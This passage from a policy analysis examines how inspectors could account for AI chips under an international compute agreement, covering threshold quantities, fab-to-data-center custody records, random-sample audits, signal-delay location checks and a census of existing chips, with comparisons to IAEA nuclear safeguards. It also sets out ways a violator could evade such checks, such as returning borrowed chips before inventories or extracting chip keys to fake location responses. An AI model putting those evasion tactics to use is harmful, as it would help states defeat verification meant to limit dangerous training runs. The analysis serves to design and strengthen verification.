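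If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year. The allowed sigma values in the table would stay the same, but each percentage would fall by more than half. For a threshold quantity of 1,000, the accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.0006 percent.

Keeping a separate account for each country makes the required precision easier to reach. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China's share of the 20.2 million is then about 2 million. An uncertainty of 304 is 0.015 percent of that, which is ten times looser than the requirement for the whole world. For a single data center with 100,000 H100s, it is 0.3 percent. Inspectors therefore gain a lot by keeping many small accounts, provided that a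 violator can't take a few chips from each.

### Where the threshold quantity comes from

The significant quantity for plutonium depends on physics and bomb design, and it is the same 8 kilograms today as in 1990. The threshold quantity for chips depends on what the agreement forbids and on how long the violator can keep working:

*number of chips = operations in the forbidden run / (operations per second per chip × seconds)*

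The table below again assumes H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Finishing in a year instead of 29 days takes about one-thirteenth as many chips.

| Size of the training run (operations) | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 79 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 790 |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 79,000 |

Published proposals cover this whole range. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's list, the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both allow runs up to 10^27. Chip accounts that could reliably detect a loss of 10,000 H100s would be good enough to enforce the 10^27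 limit, even against a violator who trains for a year. Under the draft treaty, they would miss a stock more than a hundred times larger than a violator would need to exceed the limit in that time.

Some proposals also limit computing speed, which translates directly into a number of chips. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating at 10^17 operations per second, the combined peak speed of about 100 H100s, and forbid more than 10^19, or about 10,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* would start regulating at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s, and forbid more than 10^20, or about 100,000. Even under these two proposals, which are the most permissive on training runs, regulators would need to know about fairly small groups of chips.

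The draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. A violator who already has a capable model might need only post-training. By the same arithmetic, 100 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days, and eight could reach it in a year.

How often inspectors have to count also depends on how quickly a violator could use what is missing. According to Lyman, the IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb parts in one to three weeks, and it aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month. A 29-day training run would leave inspectors about as little time. If they counted the chips only once a year, they might discover the loss long after the violator had finished the model.

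Inspectors might never discover that chips had been taken, because training doesn't use them up. A state that puts plutonium in a bomb can't return it to the store, but a violator could take 1,000 H100s the day after an inventory, train a model of 10^24 operations, and put them back well before the next one. The balance at the end of the year would be zero. Frequent counts would make this much harder, but their dates would have to be unpredictable. A violator who knew the dates could pause the training run, return the chips for each count, and then take them out again to continue.

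### Why the threshold quantity keeps falling

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that drafters would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same dangerous models, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimated threefold gain each year. At that rate, a threshold quantity of 10,000 chips would fall to about 370 in three years.

The problem gets worse if the world keeps adding chips. If the threshold quantity falls to a third of its value each year while the stock grows 2.6-fold, the accounts would have to become almost eight times as exact every year. An allowable error of 0.015 percent would shrink to about 0.002 percent after one year and 0.00025 percent after two. An agreement that also limited chip production would avoid the growth in the stock, but the threshold quantity would still fall.

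Running models is becoming more efficient too. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. An agreement that limited how many AI agents a party could run would have to lower its threshold quantity accordingly, or rate chips by the work they do.

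Training spread over many sites can make missing chips harder to notice in the accounts. A violator who needs 1,000 chips in one building has to move them all there, which is likely to leave a conspicuous gap somewhere. With distributed training of the kind Rahman models, the violator can take a few chips from each of many places and never bring them together.

Suppose a country has 500 data centers with 10,000 chips each, and innocent mistakes give each site's account a sigma of 10 chips. Inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 33 chips at any one site. A violator who took two chips from every site would have 1,000 chips and would barely change any single account. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, about 25 sites would set off the alarm in an honest year. The thefts would raise that to about 37, and inspectors might attribute the difference to chance.

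The national total would show the loss much more clearly. If the errors at different sites are unrelated, sigma for all 500 sites combined is 10 × √500, or about 224 chips. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then about 740 chips, so the missing 1,000 would probably set off the alarm. Inspectors should therefore close a balance for the whole country as well as for each data center, so that a violator gains little by spreading the thefts across sites.

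That protection disappears if the sites all make the same mistake, such as using inventory software that keeps listing faulty chips after the owner has returned them to the manufacturer. The errors would then add up, like those of the scale that always reads high. Sigma for the country could be as large as 500 × 10, or 5,000 chips, and a violator could take 1,000 without much risk of an alarm. To find them, inspectors would have to trace the faulty chips back to the manufacturer and see which ones never arrived.

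## Following each chip from wafer to destruction

Inspectors can trace a faulty chip back to its manufacturer only if someone recorded every transfer. Premise 3 assumes that such a record exists for every AI chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes keeping this record as a directory of chip owners. A group of governments would monitor the fabs together, and whoever last held a wafer or chip would be responsible if it went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique number to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage.

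### From wafer to finished chip

In a hypothetical batch, a fab starts 1,000 wafers of one AI chip design, each with room for 60 logic dies. The operator records the number of wafers started, and inspectors can check it against the logs of the machines that processed them. A few wafers usually break or go to engineers for tests, which is the first small source of error. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all 1,000 are finished, with 60,000 dies on them.

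The manufacturer then tests the dies and cuts the wafers apart. Some dies fail because a speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern has ruined a circuit. The share that passes is called the yield. It is the hardest number to check at this stage because it changes as engineers adjust the process, outsiders can't predict it precisely, and manufacturers guard it as a trade secret. If 48,000 of 60,000 dies pass, the yield is 80 percent and the other 12,000 dies become scrap.

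Inspectors would have to watch the scrap too. A die that fails the test for the best model may still work with some of its circuits switched off, and chip companies routinely sell such dies as cheaper models. A violator could therefore label usable dies as scrap and carry them out with the waste. To prevent this, inspectors could watch the manufacturer crush the scrap, or test a sample of it first.

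The good dies go to the packager, who mounts each one beside its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This step also spoils some parts. Suppose 1,000 of the 48,000 dies fail, leaving 47,000 finished chips. The packager records how many dies and memory stacks came in and how many chips went out, and inspectors can compare those figures with the fab's and the memory makers' records.

Inspectors can follow each finished chip individually once it gets a serial number. Before that, they can only compare totals, unless the manufacturer writes an identity into each die when testing it. Inspectors could then tell which die had disappeared on the way to the packager. The serial number also has to be hard to change. A sticker is easy to copy, so Shavit wants the number burned permanently into the chip.

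### Checking the yield against the memory

Suppose the fab reports 42,000 good dies instead of 48,000 and keeps the other 6,000. The reported yield is 70 percent, which is believable. But the hidden dies are useless for large AI models until someone adds memory, and the memory comes from other companies. If each chip takes six stacks, the figures no longer match:

| | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
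| Wafers started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dies that pass the test | 42,000 | 48,000 |
| Memory stacks used | 252,000 | 288,000 |

The memory makers' sales records show 288,000 stacks delivered, 36,000 more than the reported dies could use. The packager could claim that the extra stacks are in storage, but inspectors can count them there. It could also claim to have damaged them, one in eight of those delivered, but inspectors could ask to see the broken ones.

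A smaller lie might go undetected. If honest losses of memory vary by one percentage point from batch to batch, a discrepancy of about 2,880 stacks in either direction could be innocent, and that many stacks is enough for 480 chips. A violator who hid 400 chips in each of ten batches would have 4,000. Adding up the batches wouldn't help inspectors much if they had the normal loss rate wrong. They would do better to require the packager to keep every spoiled stack, so they could count the losses instead of estimating them.

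The fab could also underreport how many wafers it used. If it reports 875 wafers at the true yield of 80 percent, it again declares 42,000 good dies. The wafer supplier's records would show that the fab bought 1,000. This is a weaker check than the memory count, since most of an advanced fab's wafers go into phones and other products, and the fab could claim that the missing 125 did too. Logs from the lithography machines are more useful. A machine needs a separate set of patterns for each chip design, so its log can show how many wafers it printed with the AI chip's patterns.

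Another check is to compare reported output with packaging capacity. If a line can finish 12,000 chips a week and ran without a break for four weeks, a report of 42,000 chips is 6,000 short, or half a week's output. Other products probably don't explain the gap, because these lines package little besides AI chips.

All of these comparisons depend on the companies not coordinating false reports. A fab in Taiwan and a memory maker in South Korea answer to different governments, but a government whose own companies made the wafers, the memory and the packages could order them all to report matching false numbers.

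### Watching the fab

Because records can be false, Baker also describes how inspectors could monitor a fab physically, mostly with methods from nuclear arms control. Instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, would measure production directly. Inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials and watch the exits around the clock for undeclared shipments. American and Soviet inspectors once watched the gates of each other's missile plants this way.

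A fab might also hide extra machines. To find them, inspectors would walk through the building, compare it with its declared design to look for secret rooms, and watch the gates for incoming machine parts. They could also monitor the few companies that sell the machines.

Wafers are much harder to spot at a gate than missiles. The 125 missing wafers in the example would fit into five standard 25-wafer carriers, each light enough for one person to lift. Inspectors would have to open or scan every container leaving the site, which would slow down a plant that ships goods all day.

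Baker expects these measures, combined with inspections of data centers and controls on destruction, to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempt to get many chips to undeclared sites. That figure is a judgment based on the nuclear record, since the system is hypothetical. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they can't.

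### From the packaging plant to the data center

After packaging, the 47,000 chips go into 5,875 servers with eight chips each. The server builder records which chips are in which machine, and the buyer can check the list on delivery. Common errors at this point would be mistyping a number or swapping a part without updating the list.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy chips directly from the designer, some from a server builder, and others through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, but many small resellers around the world. The paper covers US export controls, which limit who may buy advanced chips, but its methods would also suit an international agreement.

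An auditor can compare the invoices, carrier tracking data, shipping documents and warehouse receiving records for a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as the least effective of their location checks. Companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership, and the auditor may have no right to see a foreign reseller's books. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most practical for direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

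Existing government records don't provide a full chain of custody. US export filings list what a buyer has received over time, which can differ from what is in its data center now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centers in one program for approved customers must keep them and report twice a year. Every owner would need to do the same for the chain to be complete.

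Baker would protect shipments with cameras, GPS trackers and vehicle security. If chips still disappeared on the road, inspectors could discover the loss by checking whether all the chips had arrived.

Repairs create many honest errors. When a chip fails, the owner may send it back and receive a replacement with a different number. If the owner forgets to remove the old number, both the data center and the repair shop will list the same chip. Suppose a country has a million chips, owners return 3 percent of them each year, and a repair takes a month. About 2,500 chips are then in repair at any time, which is more than a threshold quantity of 1,000. Inspectors would have to match the repair shops' records against the data centers' records, number by number.

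Resold chips are harder to track because the new owner may be small or short-lived. Shavit would exempt individuals who own a few AI chips, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total. But if the limit were eight chips, 125 owners working together could hold 1,000 chips without reporting any.

The last entry for each chip records its destruction. To prevent false reports, Baker would have inspectors attend and leave cameras to cover their absence. Shavit would also investigate if one owner lost many chips at once, for example in a fire that left nothing to identify.

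As an alternative, Baker suggests storing old chips and destroying them only once they are unusable or obsolete. But a chip that is commercially obsolete could still be useful for a violation. For example, Rahman found the A100, which dates from 2020, well suited to secret networks of small clusters.

### Checking the register with a random sample

These steps produce a register, a list of every chip with its number, owner and location. To check it, inspectors pick numbers at random, and each owner has to show them the matching chips. To decide how many chips to check, they could use the IAEA's formula or Baker's, which gives almost the same answers in the examples below:

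*n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)*

Here N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number missing, and p is the desired probability of finding at least one missing chip. A randomly chosen chip is missing with probability M/N, so if inspectors check n chips, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − M/N)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the formula. The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently and could pick the same one twice, which makes almost no difference when the register is long.

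Take the world's stock at the end of 2025, 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and treat it as 20.2 million identical chips. If 10,000 are missing and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of finding one of them:

*n = log(0.1) / log(1 − 10,000/20,200,000) ≈ 4,650*

Finding a loss of only 1,000 chips takes about 46,500 checks. For a given loss, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips on the register, so with 52 million registered, finding a loss of 10,000 would take about 12,000 checks.

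Baker multiplies n by the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the check. A 29-day training run would call for monthly checks, which come to about 56,000 chips a year to detect a loss of 10,000 chips and about 560,000 to detect a loss of 1,000. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventories at nuclear facilities. Inspectors looking for a loss of 10,000 chips would examine fewer items than states already accept, while those looking for a loss of 1,000 would examine about four times as many as the IAEA does.

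The checks would also interrupt work. Baker cautiously assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, the 56,000 checks would take up less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing time.

Inspectors have to draw the sample from the whole register. Checking 4,650 chips in one large data center would be cheaper than checking a few in each of many, but a violator may have taken all the missing chips from somewhere else. To guard against dummies, Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining the serial-number labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works.

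Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, and rate this as highly effective. It would expose an owner who has sold the chips or no longer controls them. But a violator with a hidden data center nearby could remove the requested chip from its rack and send it in, unless the notice is shorter than the time this takes. Baker raises a related problem with storage sites, whose operators could always claim to have just shipped the chips that inspectors ask for. Requiring chips to stay for a minimum period after arriving would remove that excuse.

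No sample of the register, however large, can reveal a chip that was never on it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Visiting thousands of chips every month is expensive, so several proposals would have the chips confirm their own location over the internet. GPS is a poor choice for this because its signals often can't get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking them at about $200.

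The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed*

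If a landmark in Frankfurt receives a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometers. A chip in Beijing, nearly 8,000 kilometers away, would need at least 78 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several landmarks can narrow the location further.

As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, a chip's operator can delay the chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick answer therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one may come from a distant chip, a busy network or an operator who added the delay. In a trial described in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, the method often produced false positives, in which a chip appeared to be in the wrong place even though its operator had reported its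 location truthfully.

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and would locate chips to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method and the landmarks. In tests on rented chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 kilometers in an area with many landmarks, but an older V100, which was farther from its nearest landmark, only to within 298 kilometers. Scher and Thiergart also rate the precision as relatively low, and expect such a system to take two to four years to put in place.

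This precision is often enough for export controls, where regulators mainly want to know whether a chip is in the right country. But a hidden data center could be in the same country as the declared one, or even the same city. If chips moved 30 kilometers to an undeclared site, a system accurate to 79 kilometers might not detect the move. A landmark inside every declared data center would help, but even an uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds in the chip's response time corresponds to an uncertainty of 10 kilometers in its distance from the landmark.

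A violator could also disconnect the chips. IAPS proposes treating a chip that stops responding as suspicious and sending someone to look for it. But broken chips also stop responding, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors would still need the repair and shipping records to decide which unresponsive chips to look for.

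The secret key is a more serious weakness. The landmark can confirm only that something with the right key answered quickly. If a violator extracts the keys from 1,000 chips, an ordinary computer at the declared site can answer for all of them while the chips work somewhere else. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, and a violator who owns the chips has unlimited access to them.

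Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. It would have to keep working across millions of chips, even as the chips age and their owners try to make one chip imitate another.

### What Nvidia had introduced by late 2026

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets customers monitor their data center chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the location feature would be optional software that measured delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

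Nvidia says the service is free and that customers install the software themselves. It reports on each chip's condition and can check daily whether the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. The chip signs the evidence for this check, using certificates stored on the device. The signed check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though Fleet Intelligence can still monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

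On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, 100,000 chips would equal only about 2.5 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

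An international agreement would need more than this. The owner of a hidden data center has no reason to install the software there. And because the results go to Nvidia's servers, a rival government would have to trust an American company to report them honestly, including for chips in the United States.

### Whether random audits are enough

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that inspectors wouldn't have to audit every chip or seller, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably find evidence of diversion. A basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last holder in the custody record would be responsible, so every company in the chain would have a reason to watch its stock and choose its buyers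 carefully.

The sampling formula supports this argument when the threshold quantity is large. Checking only 4,650 chips gives a 90 percent chance of exposing the loss of 10,000. But under Rahman's limit, the strictest in current proposals, 32 H100s would be enough for a violation, and the same chance of finding a loss that small would take about 1.45 million checks. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

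Making the last holder responsible would also require new law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for chips that a distributor or reseller sells on, unless they knew the reseller planned to divert them. Foreign resellers are liable, but holding them to account often requires another government's help. Even with better rules, the threat of punishment works best against companies. If a government orders a company to hand over its chips and report them stolen, the custody record shows the company as the last holder. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because inspectors may be unable to tell whether a government was behind a company's violation.

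Baker and colleagues also give reasons to distrust any part of the system that depends on the chips' security features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. The paper also cites Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in the technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect data and verify hardware. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the fab, and replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to consider that the other's designers or manufacturers might have built in a hidden weakness.

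These problems are serious for remote location checks, but much less so for an inspector who examines a chip in its rack. Baker and colleagues consider chain of custody less technically demanding than most of their other methods. They suggest checking it through inspections, possibly with cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers.

Physical checks have their own security problems. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices in a data center could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The same concern applies to instruments on a fab's machines, which might also reveal the fab's yields and production methods. The parties could agree on one simple design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit what the rest can transmit, though Baker and colleagues expect even these measures to be difficult. Human inspectors can be accompanied by the host country's representatives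 throughout the visit, as in nuclear arms control.

States may also object to revealing where their chips are. Baker thinks they could accept this, since nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

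## Chips made before the counting begins

A record that starts at the fab covers only chips that leave the fab after tracking begins. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and they would sell more while governments negotiated. The record can include these older chips only through the opening inventory, which at first would depend on what the owners report.

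Inspectors can't tell from visiting the declared chips whether the owner has others elsewhere. For that, they need evidence from someone other than the owner. Governments would also see an agreement coming, so any government that wanted a secret reserve could set chips aside months before the count, when no rule yet forbade it.

### Who owns the existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on chip owners to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

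Seven companies account for the 15.7 million. Five are hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud and data center networks. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The other two are xAI and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. Epoch AI has separate estimates for both.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share |
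|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese customers, official sales only | 1.12 million | 6% |
| All others | 3.36 million | 17% |

These figures are now a year old. If the stock has grown 2.6-fold since then and the shares haven't changed, the last row is now about 8.7 million. But the shares may well have changed. Nvidia reported that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, planned to start selling them to other companies, such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total stock nine months earlier.

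### Untraced chips and hidden chips

Most of the 3.36 million are probably not secret. Epoch AI works from company reports, analysts' estimates and news stories, and it has no full breakdown of the smaller owners. It thinks dozens of neoclouds may own most of the untraced Nvidia chips. Other owners include national laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Neoclouds advertise their chips to rent them out, and their suppliers, lenders and power companies know about the chips even if no public database lists them.

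Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden data center. This bound is weak because a million H100s could complete, in 29 days, a run of 10^27 operations, the most permissive limit in current proposals. A company whose purchases are public could also hide some of its chips, so the true maximum might be higher.

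Epoch AI's data also show who owns the chips but not which country they are in, and American hyperscalers often build abroad. If one of them had moved 50,000 chips to a site it never reported, its row in the table would be the same. Epoch AI had identified data centers holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 million.

Ownership can also be unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2. A census would have to record who owns each chip, who operates it and where it is, or two partners might each assume the other had declared it.

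China is the largest gap in the public figures. The 1.12 million figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, partly because little information is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to answer it in two ways, by adding up every known source of chips and by estimating how many chips Chinese models would need.

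### How a census would work

In *Part III* of their series on hardware that can prove how an AI chip is being used, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any registers that governments already keep. They would require registration even for fairly small holdings, because a register is cheap and would make it much easier to extend oversight later if those chips turned out to be dangerous.

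The chipmakers' records are the most useful because they don't depend on the owners' honesty. Public counts are imprecise because chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, but the companies have the invoices. Suppose they list 20 million chips by serial number, and owners declare 19.4 million and prove that they scrapped another 400,000. That leaves 200,000 chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would have the serial number and first buyer of each one, and could trace resales from there.

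Nvidia has already made a comparison of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

The method fails if the maker's records are missing or false. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and nearly all of them stay in China. For these chips, a single government could control the maker's records, the owners' declarations and the sites.

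Timing would cause many false alarms. Chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to a server builder, and the chips may not start running for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. A census on that date would have had to find millions that were still in factories, trucks and warehouses. Everyone would need to report their holdings for the same day, or a chip in transit could be counted twice or missed.

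Some owners would be afraid to come forward. A company that bought smuggled chips might expect to lose them, and the reseller might expect prosecution. Governments could offer an amnesty that waived penalties for how owners got their chips if they registered them by a deadline. After that, possessing an unregistered chip would be a violation. The US government would probably resist letting buyers keep smuggled chips, though. An amnesty also wouldn't persuade a government that wanted a secret reserve to register it.

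Aarne and Petrie hope that manufacturers could recall some of the chips after the census and fit them with verification hardware. But a recall would only reach chips that their owners have already declared. Baker and colleagues think some external devices for monitoring network traffic or power use could also work with existing chips, even those with weak built-in security. These devices would help most with older models like the H100, which can't run the signed identity check in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

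### How many chips a census would miss

Aarne and Petrie expect a census of existing chips to reach very high coverage "relatively easily", because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centers, and export controls already require these companies to keep records. They doubt that anyone could find every chip or prove that no government has a secret data center, but they think the unaccounted-for computing power would shrink to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming cards.

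The ownership figures support the first reason, since seven companies have 78 percent of the capacity. But concentration also lets a single owner hide a lot. The five hyperscalers average about 2.9 million H100-equivalents each. If one of them left 1 percent out of its declaration, the missing 29,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days.

Export records are weaker evidence than Aarne and Petrie suggest. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and an American company that installs Nvidia chips there doesn't need a US export license. Neither does a Chinese company that buys from Huawei. Even for exported chips, the records don't show which ones the buyer still has.

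The comparison with gaming cards is also too reassuring. Aarne and Petrie argue that nobody could quietly collect enough gaming cards for a large violation, because there are too few of them and the purchases would attract attention. But a hidden stock of AI chips could already be in one place, under one owner, with the fast links that large training runs need. Chips spread among a thousand universities that had lost track of them would be about as harmless as gaming cards, but the census total wouldn't distinguish them from a single hidden stock.

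Aarne and Petrie themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that governments may get companies to falsify their records. A false declaration is risky when a foreign company made the chips and inspectors can read its invoices. Aarne and Petrie's estimate is therefore plausible for Nvidia chips outside government control, but much less plausible for chips that a state both makes and uses.

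### South Africa's opening inventory

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar task in South Africa, which had enriched uranium for years before it accepted full inspections. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA that September. The agency's member states then asked it to check whether South Africa's list of installations and material was complete, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations*.

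The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "essentially looks forward", according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Under it, South Africa had to account for its nuclear material and facilities but didn't have to disclose past weapons work. A chip census could follow the same rule, since the verifying body needs to know where the chips are but doesn't need to know which models they trained.

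*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes the inspections from inside the IAEA. Inspectors spent months comparing old operating logs and accounts with the material they found. The paper notes that this took a lot of staff time and required South Africa to open closed plants and archives. In October 1992, inspectors checked the stock at every facility at nearly the same time, which would have made it hard to pass off the same material at two sites.

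The team found no evidence that the lists of facilities and material were incomplete. But when it calculated how much uranium-235 should have passed through the two enrichment plants, it found apparent discrepancies in the balances for both. Inspectors made four more visits over the following year.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Inspectors had suspected this soon after they arrived. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared that disclosing the program earlier would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team, and in 1995 it said it was satisfied that it had accounted for all the material, according to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

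South Africa's opening nuclear inventory took about four years to settle, even though the country was cooperating and had already given up its nuclear weapons. A government that was still hiding chips would cooperate less. On the other hand, for most AI chips, inspectors could check the owner's figures against those of a maker, a memory supplier and a packager in other countries. Most of the records in South Africa were the country's own, because its own plants had produced the enriched uranium.

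### Reconstructing past production

Inspectors could calculate South Africa's past output because enrichment leaves waste behind. A plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, into an enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, called tails. Since the uranium-235 in the product and the tails must add up to what went in:

*product = tails × (0.711 − % in tails) / (% in product − 0.711)*

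If a plant has 100 tonnes of tails containing 0.30 percent uranium-235, and its product was 90 percent uranium-235, it must have made about 460 kilograms of product. If the tails really contain 0.25 percent, it must have made about 516 kilograms. The difference contains some 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. With records of uneven quality, a plant with honest operators could easily show a discrepancy of this size.

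In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter used the name "nuclear archaeology" for methods that reconstruct past production from physical traces. In a reactor with a graphite core, for example, neutrons slowly change impurities in the graphite into other isotopes. Inspectors can measure a sample to estimate how many neutrons the core absorbed, and therefore how much plutonium the reactor could have made, even if someone has forged the logbooks.

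Chip production leaves fewer physical traces of this kind. A lithography machine has no equivalent of the graphite core, and a fab throws away or recycles its scrap. The best evidence is commercial, because each AI chip uses a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, packaging capacity and logic wafer. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares this consumption with estimates of supply to check its sales figures. Inspectors with access to the suppliers' books could make the same comparison far more precisely.

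Inspectors would still be working with totals. If they were unsure by one percentage point what share of memory chips had been legitimately lost, their estimate of past production could be off by about 1 percent, or 200,000 AI chips out of 20 million. With that margin of error, they would detect a very large secret stock but miss one of 50,000. Even a clear surplus would only show that someone had made more chips than owners had declared, and inspectors would still have to find them.

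The evidence for chips is at least recent. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide only about 15 percent of total capacity. Most of the invoices, shipping records and employees needed for a census should still be available, whereas a uranium plant's records may go back decades. This advantage shrinks each year governments wait after production slows.

### Whether hidden chips become less dangerous

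One might expect the problem to solve itself, because chips break and newer ones are much faster. Hidden chips do lose value compared with the rest of the world's. But better algorithms let the same chips do more, and this effect is larger than the losses:

*effective capacity after t years = chips at the start × (share that survives each year × yearly gain from algorithms)^t*

Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s, 10 percent fail each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective capacity then grows 2.7-fold a year (0.9 × 3). The table below expresses this capacity as the number of H100s needed to do the same work with first-year algorithms. The last column assumes that the world stock starts at 20.2 million and grows 2.6-fold a year.

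| Years after the count | Working chips | Effective capacity | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 90,000 | 270,000 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 81,000 | 729,000 | 0.06% |
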